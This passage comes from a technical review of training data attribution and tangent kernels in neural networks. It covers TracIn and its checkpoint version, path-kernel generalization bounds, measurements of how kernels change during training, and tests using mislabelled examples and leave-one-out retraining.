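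A TracIn score also differs from the effect of leaving out an update, even in the same run. Suppose the model f(x) = wx again trains for two steps on its one example. The first step lowers the loss by 0.375. If we omit that step and replay the second, the final loss is 0.125 instead of 0.031. The difference is only 0.094 because the second step makes up for much of the omitted one. Deng and colleagues use this difference, called the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect. Approximating it requires following the missing update through all later steps, using the second derivatives of the loss at each one. TracIn needs only first derivatives, but it doesn't account for how later training changes the effect of an earlier update.

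### Scores from a few checkpoints

Even the first-order sum requires a replay of the whole run. Most training runs save the weights at intervals, as checkpoints, and Garima and colleagues use these in a cheaper version called TracInCP:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ εₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₖ, z′),

where wₖ are the weights at checkpoint k and εₖ is the learning rate leading up to it. The derivation assumes that training visits every example exactly once between checkpoints, and it evaluates both gradients at the next checkpoint instead of at the step that used the example.

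In practice, checkpoints are often much further apart than this. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 270 epochs (passes through the data), Garima and colleagues used every 30th epoch. The sum covers only one in thirty visits to each example, so its total cannot match the fall in loss. They note that the one-visit assumption is needed only for approximate completeness, and that the scores are useful without it. They also got similar results when they weighted all checkpoints equally, regardless of the learning rate. TracInCP scores are therefore good for ranking examples, but not for measuring how much each one reduced the loss.

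The checkpoint sum also does not depend on which examples were in which batch. It treats every example as if training had used it at each checkpoint, so it can even score an example that was not in the training set. Garima and colleagues accept this reading and consider it an improvement in one respect, because the order of the examples would be different in another run. But a score that leaves out the order does not describe exactly what happened in the run that produced the model.

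The choice of checkpoints affects the scores considerably. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to the full first-order sum than the last checkpoint did. Late in training the loss is nearly flat and its gradients are tiny, so Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling steadily. They warn that using the final model alone could give noisy results. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) nevertheless uses only the final checkpoint. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists reliance on selected checkpoints as a possible source of inaccuracy in TracInCP.

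*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes TracInCP among the methods it compares. For the language task QNLI, it averages the TracInCP scores from 20 training runs, with five checkpoints each. Averaging reduces the noise, but the result describes the training procedure rather than any one of the 20 models.

Garima and colleagues expect the TracInCP formula to stay the same for other optimizers, and they trained one of their models, which predicts California house prices, with Adam. The results of Guo and colleagues are a reason for caution, because Adam's rescaling of the gradients can reverse the sign of a similarity. A plain dot product could then count a training example as harmful when the actual update helped.

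To illustrate the scores, Garima and colleagues trained a text classifier on short encyclopedia entries. The model correctly classified a test entry about the Spanish politician Manuel Azaña as describing an office holder. The training entries with the most negative scores for this test entry described artists with some connection to politics, such as a pop singer who was also a politician. Before selecting these entries, they removed the training examples that the model misclassified. Such examples have large loss gradients, and because each score contains the training example's loss derivative as a factor, they get large scores for many different test points and reveal little about any particular one.

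A gradient has one entry for each weight, so storing one for each example and checkpoint takes a lot of space. Garima and colleagues compress the gradients by multiplying each one by the same random matrix, which gives a much shorter vector and keeps dot products correct on average. *Traceprop* (2026) compresses and stores the gradients that training already computes, so no separate pass over the training set is needed afterwards.

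### The loss path kernel in generalization bounds

Chen and colleagues introduced the loss path kernel to bound the generalization gap, rather than for attribution. The gap is a model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data. The standard tool for bounding it is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs. The worse the match, the smaller the gap must be. This complexity is known to be small for kernel machines with a fixed kernel and a short weight vector.

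The loss path kernel depends on the training set, because a different set would have led to a different path. Chen and colleagues therefore consider all the kernels that training sets of the same size could have produced. Their bound includes a term for how much the value for each pair of points varies across these kernels.

To test the bound, they trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to tell 1s from 7s on 1,000 MNIST images, solving gradient flow numerically. The kernel formula reproduced the loss curves of five randomly chosen training images. They report a bound of 0.03, compared with 140.7 for an older bound based on the size of the weights and 1.44 for one based on the infinite-width NTK. The last two are uninformative because the theory already assumes that losses are at most 1.

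However, the figure of 0.03 can't be the whole guarantee, because the full inequality also contains the term 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 0.13. Chen and colleagues also had to estimate the worst case over all training sets from at most 100 sampled ones. The bound is still far better than competing bounds, but 0.03 is an estimate, not a proven limit.

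Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, remove the need for other training sets. They prove that changing one training example moves the trained weights only a little if the training time is short enough, so the kernels from different training sets are similar too. The main term of their bound is

Γ = (2/n) √(L(w₀) − L(w_T)) √(Σ ∫₀ᵀ |∇ℓ(zᵢ)|² dt),

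where L is the average training loss. The first square root comes from completeness. If we add up the loss path kernel over all pairs of training examples and divide by n², we get exactly the fall in the average training loss. The second contains each example's kernel value with itself, which grows for as long as the example's loss gradient stays large.

They computed Γ while ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on all of CIFAR-10, and Γ closely followed the true generalization gap. In a smaller experiment with 4,000 pictures of cats and dogs, they replaced some labels with random ones, and both Γ and the gap rose with the share of random labels. Random labels are harder to fit, which keeps the loss gradients large for longer. Γ therefore measures one way in which the kernels of networks trained on correct labels differ from those of networks trained on shuffled labels.

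The proof gives weaker support than these experiments suggest. For non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, the bound has another error term besides Γ. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, this term no longer shrinks as the dataset grows. The theory also assumes infinitely small steps, with large learning rates left to future work.

A quantity like this can be useful even without a guarantee if it ranks models well. In the 2023 paper, Chen and colleagues used a simplified version of their bound, together with the training loss, to choose among 100 random architectures after only two epochs of training. On CIFAR-10, the chosen architectures reached an average accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 94.4% for the best in the whole collection.

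### Linear layers as attention over past inputs

Most of the weights in a neural network belong to linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix W. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply the old perceptron argument to each of these layers separately. Every use of a training example adds a simple product to the matrix, so after training

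W = W₀ + Σ eₜ xₜᵀ,

where xₜ is the input that the layer received on the t-th use of an example, and eₜ is minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a new input x, the layer therefore computes

Wx = W₀x + Σ eₜ (xₜ · x).

This sum is a simple form of attention, the operation in which a transformer compares a query with stored keys and adds up the corresponding values. Here the query is the new input, the keys are the layer's past inputs, and the values are the error signals eₜ.

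The dual form, unlike Domingos's theorem, is exact for steps of any size, because a layer's output is linear in the layer's own weights. The dual form's two factors also appear in TracIn. For a single linear layer, the dot product of two loss gradients is the dot product of the layer's inputs times the dot product of the gradients with respect to its outputs. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, computing it this way takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million, and Garima and colleagues use this to speed up TracIn.

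The price of exactness is that the formula explains each layer's output only in terms of that layer's input, which also depends on training. We can see this in the three-weight example, f(x) = a(b · x), where a is the last layer. Training changed a from 1 to 1.125 and b from (0, 1) to (0.75, 1). At x₁ = (1, 0), the last layer receives 0.75, and the dual form splits its output into

1 × 0.75 + 0.125 × 0.75 = 0.75 + 0.09375.

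The dual form of the last layer assigns 0.75 to that layer's initial weight and 0.09375 to the training example. But the untrained network's output at x₁ was 0, so the whole output of 0.84375 is due to training. Most of the effect of training went through b, which the dual form of the last layer cannot show. The path kernel includes this effect because it uses the gradient with respect to all the weights.

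Irie and colleagues recorded every layer input while they trained an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 800 neurons. Training took 3,000 steps with 128 images per step, so they stored 384,000 inputs per layer, or roughly 900 million numbers across all layers. For each test image, they added up the attention weights xₜ · x by the class of the training image. When the network classified the test image correctly, the class with the largest total in the last layer was also correct 84.7% of the time. When the network was wrong, that class matched the network's answer in 60.1% of cases and the true label in 20.6%. These totals leave out the error signals, so they measure how similar the stored inputs are to the test input, not how much each one changed the output.

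Another experiment by Irie and colleagues bears on Domingos's claim that networks memorize their training examples. They trained a network on MNIST and then on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and its accuracy on MNIST fell from 97% to 45%. In the dual form, every MNIST example is still in the sum after the second round of training, and they remark that in this sense nothing is forgotten. Removing the Fashion-MNIST terms from every layer would restore the network's earlier performance on digits, but the network can't remove them, so it can't always use the MNIST examples that are still in the sum. For instance, a test image of a 1 also resembled many stored pictures of dresses, which were labeled 3, so the network answered 3.

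### Axioms for attribution scores

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, approach attribution from the opposite direction. They list properties that any good score should have, and then ask which formulas have them. Three of the properties concern how training examples affect one another:

- If an example has no effect on itself, it has no effect on any other point.
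- If A has no effect on B, then B has no effect on A, provided that each has some effect on itself.
- For any cycle of examples, the product of the scores is the same in both directions, so A to B, B to C and C to A gives the same product as A to C, C to B and B to A.

Two further axioms are more technical. One requires the score to change continuously with the test point, and the other requires every square table of scores between training examples to have a non-negative determinant. Tsai and colleagues prove that the scores satisfying all five have the form

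score of example i for test point x = aᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

with a continuous kernel K and a coefficient aᵢ that does not depend on the test point. They call such scores generalized representers. As stated, the determinant axiom also rules out negative coefficients. A table with a single entry contains an example's score for itself, so the axiom would forbid an example with a low target from lowering its own output.

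The terms of the output identity generally fail these axioms. Suppose the learning rate is 1 and the tangent kernel between A and B is 1 at one step and −1 at the next. If the loss derivative of A is −1 at both steps, its contributions to the output at B are 1 and −1, which add up to 0. If the loss derivative of B is −1 and then −0.5, its contributions to the output at A are 1 and −0.5, which add up to 0.5. So B has an effect on A even though A has none on B. This can't happen if the tangent kernel is constant, because each term is then a fixed coefficient times a fixed kernel value.

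The loss path kernel's scores satisfy all five axioms if the loss gradients are continuous and we treat each input and its label as one point, which makes every coefficient 1. An example's score for itself is the integral of a squared length, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the example never moved the weights. Tsai and colleagues also have a sixth axiom, efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the model's output at the test point. The path-kernel formulas satisfy it only for the change in output or loss since the start of training, because the untrained model's output or loss can't be attributed to any training example.

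TracInCP uses the same checkpoints for every example, so its scores form a valid kernel with all coefficients equal to 1. The full first-order sum is a more accurate approximation, but it counts only the steps that used the training example, so its scores may not be symmetric, as a kernel's must be. Suppose training used example A only once, when the loss gradients of A and B were perpendicular, and used B only once, when they were not. Then A has a score of zero for B, but B has a non-zero score for A.

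That is a reason not to treat the axioms as a test of accuracy. A score that follows a particular training run has to reflect when each example was used and how the similarities changed in between, and neither has to be symmetric. The axioms also allow any continuous kernel, including one unrelated to the model. Tsai and colleagues use this freedom to build scores from a single kernel taken from the trained network. They apply TracInCP to the output instead of the loss. It then uses a different kernel and different coefficients at each checkpoint, so they count it as an extension of their framework rather than a member of it.

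## Measurements of tangent kernels in trained networks

Tsai and colleagues build their scores from a single kernel of the trained network. One kernel is enough to describe a whole training run if the tangent kernel stays almost constant, as Jacot and colleagues proved it does in the infinite-width limit. Domingos's coefficients would then be nearly the same for every test point. How much the kernel changes in a network of practical size has to be measured.

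The three-weight example shows how using a single tangent kernel can give the wrong change at another input. Training on x₁ = (1, 0) raised the output there from 0 to 0.84375 and the output at (0, 1) by 0.125. Suppose we choose the coefficient of x₁ so that the kernel machine reproduces the change at x₁. With the initial kernel, the predicted change at (0, 1) is zero, because the two inputs had no similarity yet. With the final kernel, their similarity is 0.75 and the predicted change is 0.346, almost three times the true one, because a similarity that existed only at the end is applied to the whole run.

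### How fast the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the tangent kernel of ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, during 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. To compare the kernel at two points in training, they computed the matrix of kernel values between pairs of examples at each point. They defined the distance between the two matrices as one minus their cosine similarity, so the distance is zero if the kernel has only grown by a constant factor.

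The kernel changed quickly for the first two or three epochs, then at a much lower, roughly constant speed for the rest of training. Many training schedules lower the learning rate later on, which could by itself explain a slowdown, so Fort and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 run with a constant learning rate. They saw the same pattern, and found similar results for other convolutional networks.

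The distance between two kernels can be small even when individual similarities have changed a lot. In the three-weight example, the distance between the first and last kernels on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is only 0.08, although the similarity of these two inputs rose from 0 to 0.75.

Fort and colleagues copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies with different random batches. Copies made in the first epochs ended up in separate regions of low loss, with a barrier of higher error on the straight line between their weights. For copies made after two to five epochs, the barrier was close to zero. So the kernel changes fastest in the same period when the order of the data most influences where training ends up.

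Attribution methods that use only a few checkpoints can miss the early phase of training, when the kernel changes quickly. Garima and colleagues used checkpoints from every 30th epoch for their CIFAR-10 classifier. If its kernel behaved like ResNet20's, the fast phase ended long before their first checkpoint after the start of training.

### Kernel machines with a frozen kernel

A kernel can change a lot without becoming more useful, so several groups tested how well a model predicts after its kernel is fixed. Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20 normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at the current weights, and then trained only the approximation. A model linearized after three or four epochs made at most a third as many errors as one linearized at the start. A model linearized between epochs 30 and 90 matched the fully trained network.

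They also compared linearized training with ordinary training at a very low learning rate. Ordinary training still did better if the comparison began in the first few epochs. The change in the kernel is therefore useful even when the steps are small.

In this test, the linearized model starts with everything the network has already learned, so its success does not come from the kernel alone. In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) instead fitted a new predictor from scratch. He trained networks with about 100,000 weights to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits (3 from 8, and 5 from 6) and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. At various epochs, he extracted the tangent kernel and used it in a support vector machine, a kernel machine that separates the two classes of training examples by the widest possible margin. He averaged the results over ten runs.

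For fully connected networks on the digits, and for a convolutional network on cats and dogs, the kernel after training gave much lower test error than the initial one. Most of the improvement came within a few epochs. For a convolutional network on the digits, the initial kernel already performed well, and training improved it little. The kernel machine also outperformed the network for much of training, until the network caught up. Long concludes that for most of training the network is in effect learning a linear model over features it formed much earlier.

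Long's other tests partly show how training changes the kernel. He swapped the top left and bottom right quarters of each image, which destroys its overall layout but leaves most local detail intact. In the convolutional networks, training made the gradients of the original and the altered image less similar, so the kernel came to depend more on the layout. Fully connected networks did not show this clearly. In most cases, training also made the kernel less sensitive to small shifts, rotations and zooms. Larger learning rates produced better kernels at the same training loss, so gradient flow may be least accurate for the runs that produce the most useful kernels.

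Training does not always improve the kernel. In *Gradient Kernel Regression*, Calder (2021) fitted a regression on the kernel of an untrained convolutional network and told the digits 1 and 7 apart with 99% accuracy. The network itself needed several epochs of training to match that. In a second experiment, Calder added new layers to ResNet-50, an image network already trained on millions of pictures, and computed the kernel from the new layers only. For birds and cats from CIFAR-10, the kernel worked best before the new layers were trained. Calder suggests that the kernel's power may come solely from the architecture. But telling 1 from 7 is easy, and the features in the second experiment came from ResNet-50's earlier training.

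### How the comparison changes with more data

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how quickly test error falls as the training set grows, because a method that does better with 1,000 examples may do worse with 100,000. The error often falls roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training examples and a larger β means faster improvement.

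Their main task was to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images resembling those in CIFAR-10. They used a small convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer. They trained the network and the kernel models with the same optimizer settings, using a parameterization in which all of them would agree at infinite width. The last column of the table gives the factor by which the dataset must grow to halve the error, calculated from the exponent.

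| Predictor | Exponent β | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | about 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Tangent kernel at the start | 0.185 | about 42 times |
| Final kernel of a network trained on 16,000 images | 0.103 | about 840 times |
| Final kernel of a network trained on 64,000 images | 0.097 | about 1,270 times |

Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide had exponents of about 0.28, still well above those of the kernels. The advantage also persisted with a learning rate three times higher or ten times lower, with full-batch training, and without momentum. With 4,000 training images, widening the network first reduced its test error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The infinite-width limit is therefore a poor approximation of this network.

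The final kernels, in the last two rows of the table, have the smallest exponents, but the one from 64,000 images still predicts better than the one from 16,000. The exponents are probably small because these kernels already contain much of what the network learned, so fitting them to more images adds little. If we instead take a new final kernel for each dataset size and fit it to the same images, its error closely follows the network's. Fitting it to an equal number of fresh images gives similar results.

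That match is less surprising because a network with a linear output layer is always a linear function of its own final gradients. The experiment also shows that ordinary fitting finds a predictor about as good as the network.

Vyas and colleagues also question whether the kernel settles after a few epochs. They extracted the kernel at many points during a run on 64,000 images and fitted each version to the whole training set. With both time and error on logarithmic axes, the kernel hardly improved during the first half-epoch, then improved at a steady rate until the network's training error fell below 5%, after 32 epochs. Steady improvement on these axes looks like a fast phase followed by a slow one on ordinary axes. For example, an error that halves between epochs 1 and 4 and again between epochs 4 and 16 follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, but on ordinary axes it drops quickly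 and then levels off.

They consider their measurements compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, and part of the disagreement is about how to plot the results. The two groups also emphasize different quantities. The kernel matrix's rate of change can level off while the kernel's predictions keep improving. On either reading, no single early snapshot of the kernel can represent it for the rest of training.

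### Alignment with the labels

One way to describe the direction of the change is kernel-target alignment, which compares the kernel with the labels. With labels of +1 and −1, it is the cosine similarity between the matrix of kernel values and an ideal matrix, whose entries are 1 for two examples of the same class and −1 for two examples of different classes. According to Long, Baratin and colleagues had earlier found in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that alignment rises during training.

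*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reports the same for a residual network trained on CIFAR-5m. The alignment improved throughout training while the size of the kernel stayed roughly constant, so the kernel changed mostly in its pattern of similarities between inputs. The test loss also improved faster than the final kernel predicts, which suggests that the kernel's continuing change contributed to the improvement.

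In a March 2026 paper, Guo and colleagues observed this for individual inputs. They used the normalized kernel, the tangent kernel divided by the lengths of the two gradients, so that its values lie between −1 and 1. One class lay on a circle of radius 1, and the other inside a disc of radius about 0.89. The 100 training points nearest to a given point by ordinary distance often came from both classes, but as training went on, the 100 most similar points according to the kernel came increasingly from a single class.

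The similarity between the centre of the disc and another point in the disc, halfway to the circle, quickly rose to nearly 1. The similarity between the centre and a point on the circle fell towards zero and sometimes became negative. This happened under plain SGD, momentum, RMSprop and Adam. Momentum separated the classes fastest, and under RMSprop and Adam the similarities rose and fell during training.

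Guo and colleagues computed the normalized kernel for ten images from each class of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Before training, the similarities within classes overlapped with those between classes. After training, images of the same class were very similar and images of different classes had similarities close to zero.

A kernel like this works well for classification but less well for attribution. If a test image has almost the same similarity to every training image of its class, the kernel identifies the class but hardly distinguishes the individual images. The normalized values also leave out the lengths of the gradients, which affect how much each example contributed.

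### Explaining a network with one snapshot

To use a single kernel as an explanation, we first have to fit a kernel machine to it. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, compute an approximate tangent kernel at the end of training and fit the predictor

g(x) = Wκ(x) + b,

where κ(x) lists the similarities of x to all N training examples. The matrix W has one coefficient for each class and training example, and b has one bias for each class. They fit W and b to the network's own training data with the cross-entropy loss. The score of example i for class c is then its coefficient times its similarity to x, plus an equal share of the bias:

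W_ci κ(x, xᵢ) + b_c/N.

These scores add up exactly to the output of g. The coefficients are the same for every test point, so g is a kernel machine by the standard definition. Unlike TracIn, the method needs no label for the test point.

But the scores explain the predictions of g, a surrogate for the network. The network never used the coefficients in W, and a surrogate can make the same predictions while attributing them differently to the training examples. In the three-weight example, a kernel machine with the final kernel matches the network at x₁ but nearly triples the effect of x₁ on the prediction at (0, 1).

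Engel and colleagues therefore consider it essential to check how closely g follows the network. Two classifiers that are both right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of the inputs, so equal test accuracy is not enough. They use the rank correlation between the probabilities that g and the network give to the correct class, which is 1 when both rank the test inputs in the same order. They also check whether the two make the same mistakes. They found consistent correlations in experiments that included ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and the language model BERT-base on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

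A rank correlation is still a loose test, because it would be perfect even if the surrogate's probabilities were all half the network's. If the outputs matched exactly, the training examples' scores could still be wrong.

The snapshot avoids replaying training, but the kernel can still be large. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the full tangent kernel compares 500,000 gradients with one another, which produces 250 billion numbers, or a terabyte at four bytes each. Engel and colleagues make the kernel a hundred times smaller by storing one number for each pair of images, the sum of the ten products in which both gradients belong to the same class. After they normalized it, this kernel gave the most consistent results of those they tested.

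They also shorten the gradients to 10,240 entries by random projection. For a network with ten million weights, this cuts gradient storage about a thousandfold. By their formulas, the computing time for 50,000 images would fall only about fivefold, because the projection would then take the largest share of the time.

Their projection builds on TRAK, a 2023 attribution method that also uses the trained network's gradients. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, describe TRAK as replacing the network with a linear kernel approximation and using projected gradients to compute leave-one-out effects. These effects are much easier to compute for a linear model because, for some losses, we can calculate the result of retraining without doing it.

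Suppose, for instance, that a linear model with features φ(x) fits its data by least squares. Let A be the sum of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training examples, and let rᵢ be the residual of example i. If A is invertible, removing example i and refitting changes the prediction at x by exactly

φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(xᵢ) rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), with hᵢ = φ(xᵢ)ᵀA⁻¹φ(xᵢ).

The duplicated example in the first section has zero residual and zero effect. Unlike the plain tangent kernel, the matrix A⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that many examples share. For a neural network, the formula describes retraining the linear approximation, whereas retraining the network itself could also change its features.

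### Following the run step by step

Using the full training path makes refitting unnecessary. Bell and colleagues' exact path kernel can match a network's outputs to machine precision, but it needs the weights from every training step. Incudini and colleagues also used the full path, but they refitted the coefficients with a support vector machine, so their model is again a surrogate for the network.

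Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, use a cheaper approximation that also needs no refitting. At each step, they multiply the test point's gradient by the change in the weights, and they add up the results:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Σₛ ∇fₛ(x) · Δwₛ.

For plain SGD, this is the discrete sum from the section on finite steps. Writing it in terms of the actual weight changes Δwₛ also covers other optimizers, since Δwₛ already includes any momentum or rescaling. To divide the total among the training examples, we still need a formula for how each example contributed to the update.

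One test of the approximation used a fully connected ReLU network with three layers of width 200, trained on 1,000 MNIST images to tell 3 from 5. At small learning rates, the approximation's average error on 1,000 test images was negligible. A single linearization at the starting weights had errors orders of magnitude larger. Both methods use only first derivatives, but the approximation is more accurate because it recomputes the gradients after each step. It needed smaller learning rates with AdamW, a variant of Adam, than with SGD to be equally accurate, because AdamW's rescaling leads to larger updates.

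The method needs a gradient for every training and test example at every step, so 1,000 of each and 5,000 steps would require ten million gradients. Jeffares and colleagues present it as a tool for analysis and expect it to require too much computation for very large networks and datasets without further approximations.

For squared error, they also rewrite the sum in terms of the training labels. Each residual contains a label and an earlier prediction, and we can expand the earlier prediction in the same way until only labels and the untrained model remain:

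f(x) ≈ c(x) + Σ sᵢ(x) yᵢ.

The label formula can give very different contributions from the integral identity. In the linear regression from the first section, with targets 1 and 0 and the test point (2, 1), the coefficients of the two labels after two steps are 0.75 and 1. The prediction is 0.75 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.75, so the second example appears to add nothing. In the path-kernel sum, the examples contribute 1.5 and −0.75. The second example lowered the prediction because the first example had raised the model's output on it above its target of 0. The path-kernel sum assigns this correction to the example that caused the update, while the label formula assigns it to the labels that determined the residual.

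Jeffares and colleagues use the label coefficients to measure a trained network's complexity. Their measure is n times the average squared length of the coefficient vector s(x), where n is the number of training examples. A model that always predicts the average label has a complexity of 1, and one that copies the label of a single training example has a complexity of n.

They computed this complexity measure separately for training and test inputs in double descent, where test error rises and then falls again as the network gets larger, and in grokking, where test error falls long after the network has fitted its training data. In both cases, the unusual behaviour coincided with a growing difference between the complexity on training inputs and on test inputs. The measure can't be computed from the final network alone, because the coefficients depend on the kernels from every training step.

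### Do networks only interpolate?

Domingos expects networks to do poorly far from their training examples, and Courtois and colleagues tested this on tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest task, the training points lay either on a circle of radius 1 or inside a disc of radius 0.5. The network classified all of them correctly, and its decision boundary had a radius of about 0.75, midway between the disc and the circle. A support vector machine that used the network's final gradients as features produced almost the same boundary.

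The kernel and ordinary distance gave much the same nearest neighbours in this task, unlike in the similar task by Guo and colleagues. The gap between the classes is five times as wide here, so ordinary distance already separates them well. The kernel helps more when classes lie close together.

The shape-filling network was a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several scales. It trained on 10,000 outlines of connected shapes. Courtois and colleagues scored each result as the area shared by the predicted and true shapes, divided by the total area the two cover. The average score was 99.80%, and the network also filled some complicated shapes it had never seen. But it scored only 51% on a still more complex shape, which a network that had learned the counting rule would also have filled.

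The U-Net's failure is weak evidence about path kernels. Courtois and colleagues could not compute the tangent kernel for a network this large, and they trained it with an optimizer that their version of the theorem does not cover. A network may fail on unfamiliar shapes for many reasons, and the experiment does not connect this failure to any measured similarity.

The one-dimensional version of the task gives a better test, because the right solution is known. For two pixels u and v, each 0 or 1, the expression

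max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u)

is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. It therefore gives the parity of u + v. Applying it again to pairs of results halves the row each time, so seven rounds give the parity of 128 pixels. Courtois and colleagues built a convolutional ReLU network with this structure, for which a width of 2 is enough in principle.

With a width below 8, training never found the rule unless it started very close to a solution worked out by hand. With a width of 8 or more, it found the rule without such a start. The network learned the rule from 10,000 of the more than 10¹⁴ possible rows with 10 outline pixels. With extra convolutions, it learned only an approximation. After training on rows with 10 outline pixels, its error was about 0.001 on such rows and 0.01 on rows with 20.

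The optimizer can matter as much as the architecture. In a smaller task, a fully connected network was trained on 1,024 rows of 64 pixels, each with two outline pixels, to classify whether the middle pixel lay between them. It then classified all 2,016 possible inputs correctly. With more than two outline pixels, the network made accurate predictions outside the training set when trained with Adam, but not with plain full-batch gradient descent.

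Courtois and colleagues take the fragility of these successes as support for Domingos's view. They are right that a suitable architecture does not guarantee that training finds the rule, but the claim that networks *only* interpolate is stronger. The parity network is a counterexample if the claim means that networks fail on inputs unlike their training data. The claim could instead mean only that the integral identity holds, but then it can't be used to predict failure.

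Guo and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that failure occurs when a test input's gradient points in directions that no training gradient covers. They illustrate this with a network of six neurons that each compute aᵢ max(0, x − bᵢ). The target is 2x + 1, and the training inputs run from 0 to 1.98. A neuron whose threshold b starts at 2 is inactive on every training input, so its gradients there are zero and training never changes it. Above x = 2 it switches on and adds a(x − 2) to the output, with a still at its starting value. In their experiment, the test error stayed higher with such a neuron than when all the thresholds started inside the training range.

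This explains the failure in terms of the kernel, because the neuron contributes nothing to the tangent kernel between any training example and any test point. But as a general test, the condition is too easy to meet. In a network with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, a single output's training gradients span at most 50,000 of the million dimensions. The gradient of almost any new input, including those the network classifies correctly, will then have some component outside that span. We would need to know how large that component is and how much it affects the output.

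The image experiments are harder to interpret. A network trained on handwritten digits recognized printed 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 fairly well, but often failed on 6, 7 and 9. It tended to do better on digits whose printed and handwritten forms had similar gradients. This is useful evidence that the kernel is related to success on unfamiliar data, though there were only ten printed images of each digit.

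In another test, images of the letters M, N, U, V and A had low similarity to all the digits. Guo and colleagues count this as a sign of limited generalization, but a digit classifier has no correct answer for a letter, so we would want low similarity to every digit. Similarly, the gradients of a network trained only on the digits 0 to 4 did not separate the digits 5 to 9 into clear groups, but nothing in its training required it to tell those digits apart.

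## Tests of the scores: mislabelled examples and retraining

Attribution scores can add up to the right total without predicting anything else. Researchers have tested whether the scores do predict more by using them to find mislabelled training examples and by comparing them with the effects of retraining without part of the data.

### Finding mislabelled images

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels. They first trained a model on the correct data. For 10% of the 50,000 training images, they then replaced the label with the wrong class that this model rated highest. After training a ResNet-56 network on the altered data, they ranked the images by self-influence, which is the TracInCP score of an image for its own loss:

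Σ εₖ |∇ℓ(wₖ, z)|².

They expected wrongly labelled images to rank high, because such images are outliers and little else in the data helps the network learn their labels.

The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 4,000 of the 5,000 altered images, compared with about 1,000 expected from a random ranking. Influence functions and representer points each found less than half. Influence functions use the curvature of the loss at the final weights to estimate the effect of removing an example. Representer points express the last layer as a kernel machine. All three methods used only the last layer of the network. Correcting the labels that TracIn found improved test accuracy more than correcting those the other methods found. TracIn also outperformed both methods on MNIST, where the full first-order sum found the altered images only slightly faster than the checkpoint version.

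When self-influence is computed from the last layer alone, it depends on the squared length of that layer's gradient. With the cross-entropy loss, this is the squared length of the hidden activations times the squared length of the errors, which are the predicted probabilities minus the label. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9. With the correct label, the errors are −0.1 and 0.1, and their squared length is 0.02. With the wrong label, they are 0.9 and −0.9, and their squared length is 1.62, which is 81 times as large. Self-influence is therefore high for images whose given labels still had a low predicted probability at the checkpoints.

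By the end of training, the network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it must have fitted at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong ones. Most of the signal probably came from earlier checkpoints. The choice of checkpoint also affected which errors ranked high, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th epoch and more trucks at the 150th.

This test uses only each example's score with itself. Changing the directions of the gradients but not their lengths could change every score between different examples, but the ranking would stay the same. So the test cannot show that TracIn finds the training examples responsible for a given prediction. It also doesn't show that we need attribution to find wrong labels, because an example's training loss may reveal them too. Garima and colleagues acknowledge that other methods detect mislabelled data without any notion of influence. The result is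 still useful for cleaning datasets.

### Credit for an example and the effect of removing it

The duplicated example from the first section shows why a correct account of training can fail to predict the effect of removing an example. Each of the two copies got half the credit, but deleting one made no difference after training to convergence. With a limited number of steps, the effect of deleting one depends on how long we train.

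Let f(x) = wx start at w = 0 and train on two copies of x = 1 with target 1, using full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.25. Each step closes half of the remaining gap to the target with both copies, but only a quarter with one. The loss at x = 1 starts at 0.5.

| Steps | Each copy's share of the fall in loss | Leave-one-out effect of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.028 |
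| 20 | 0.250 | 0.000005 |

Each copy's share settles at 0.25, while the effect of removing one copy falls towards zero. When one copy is missing, the other copy's residual stays large for longer, so that copy moves the weight further than it did in the original run. A path-based score cannot include this compensation because it uses only the updates that took place in the original run.

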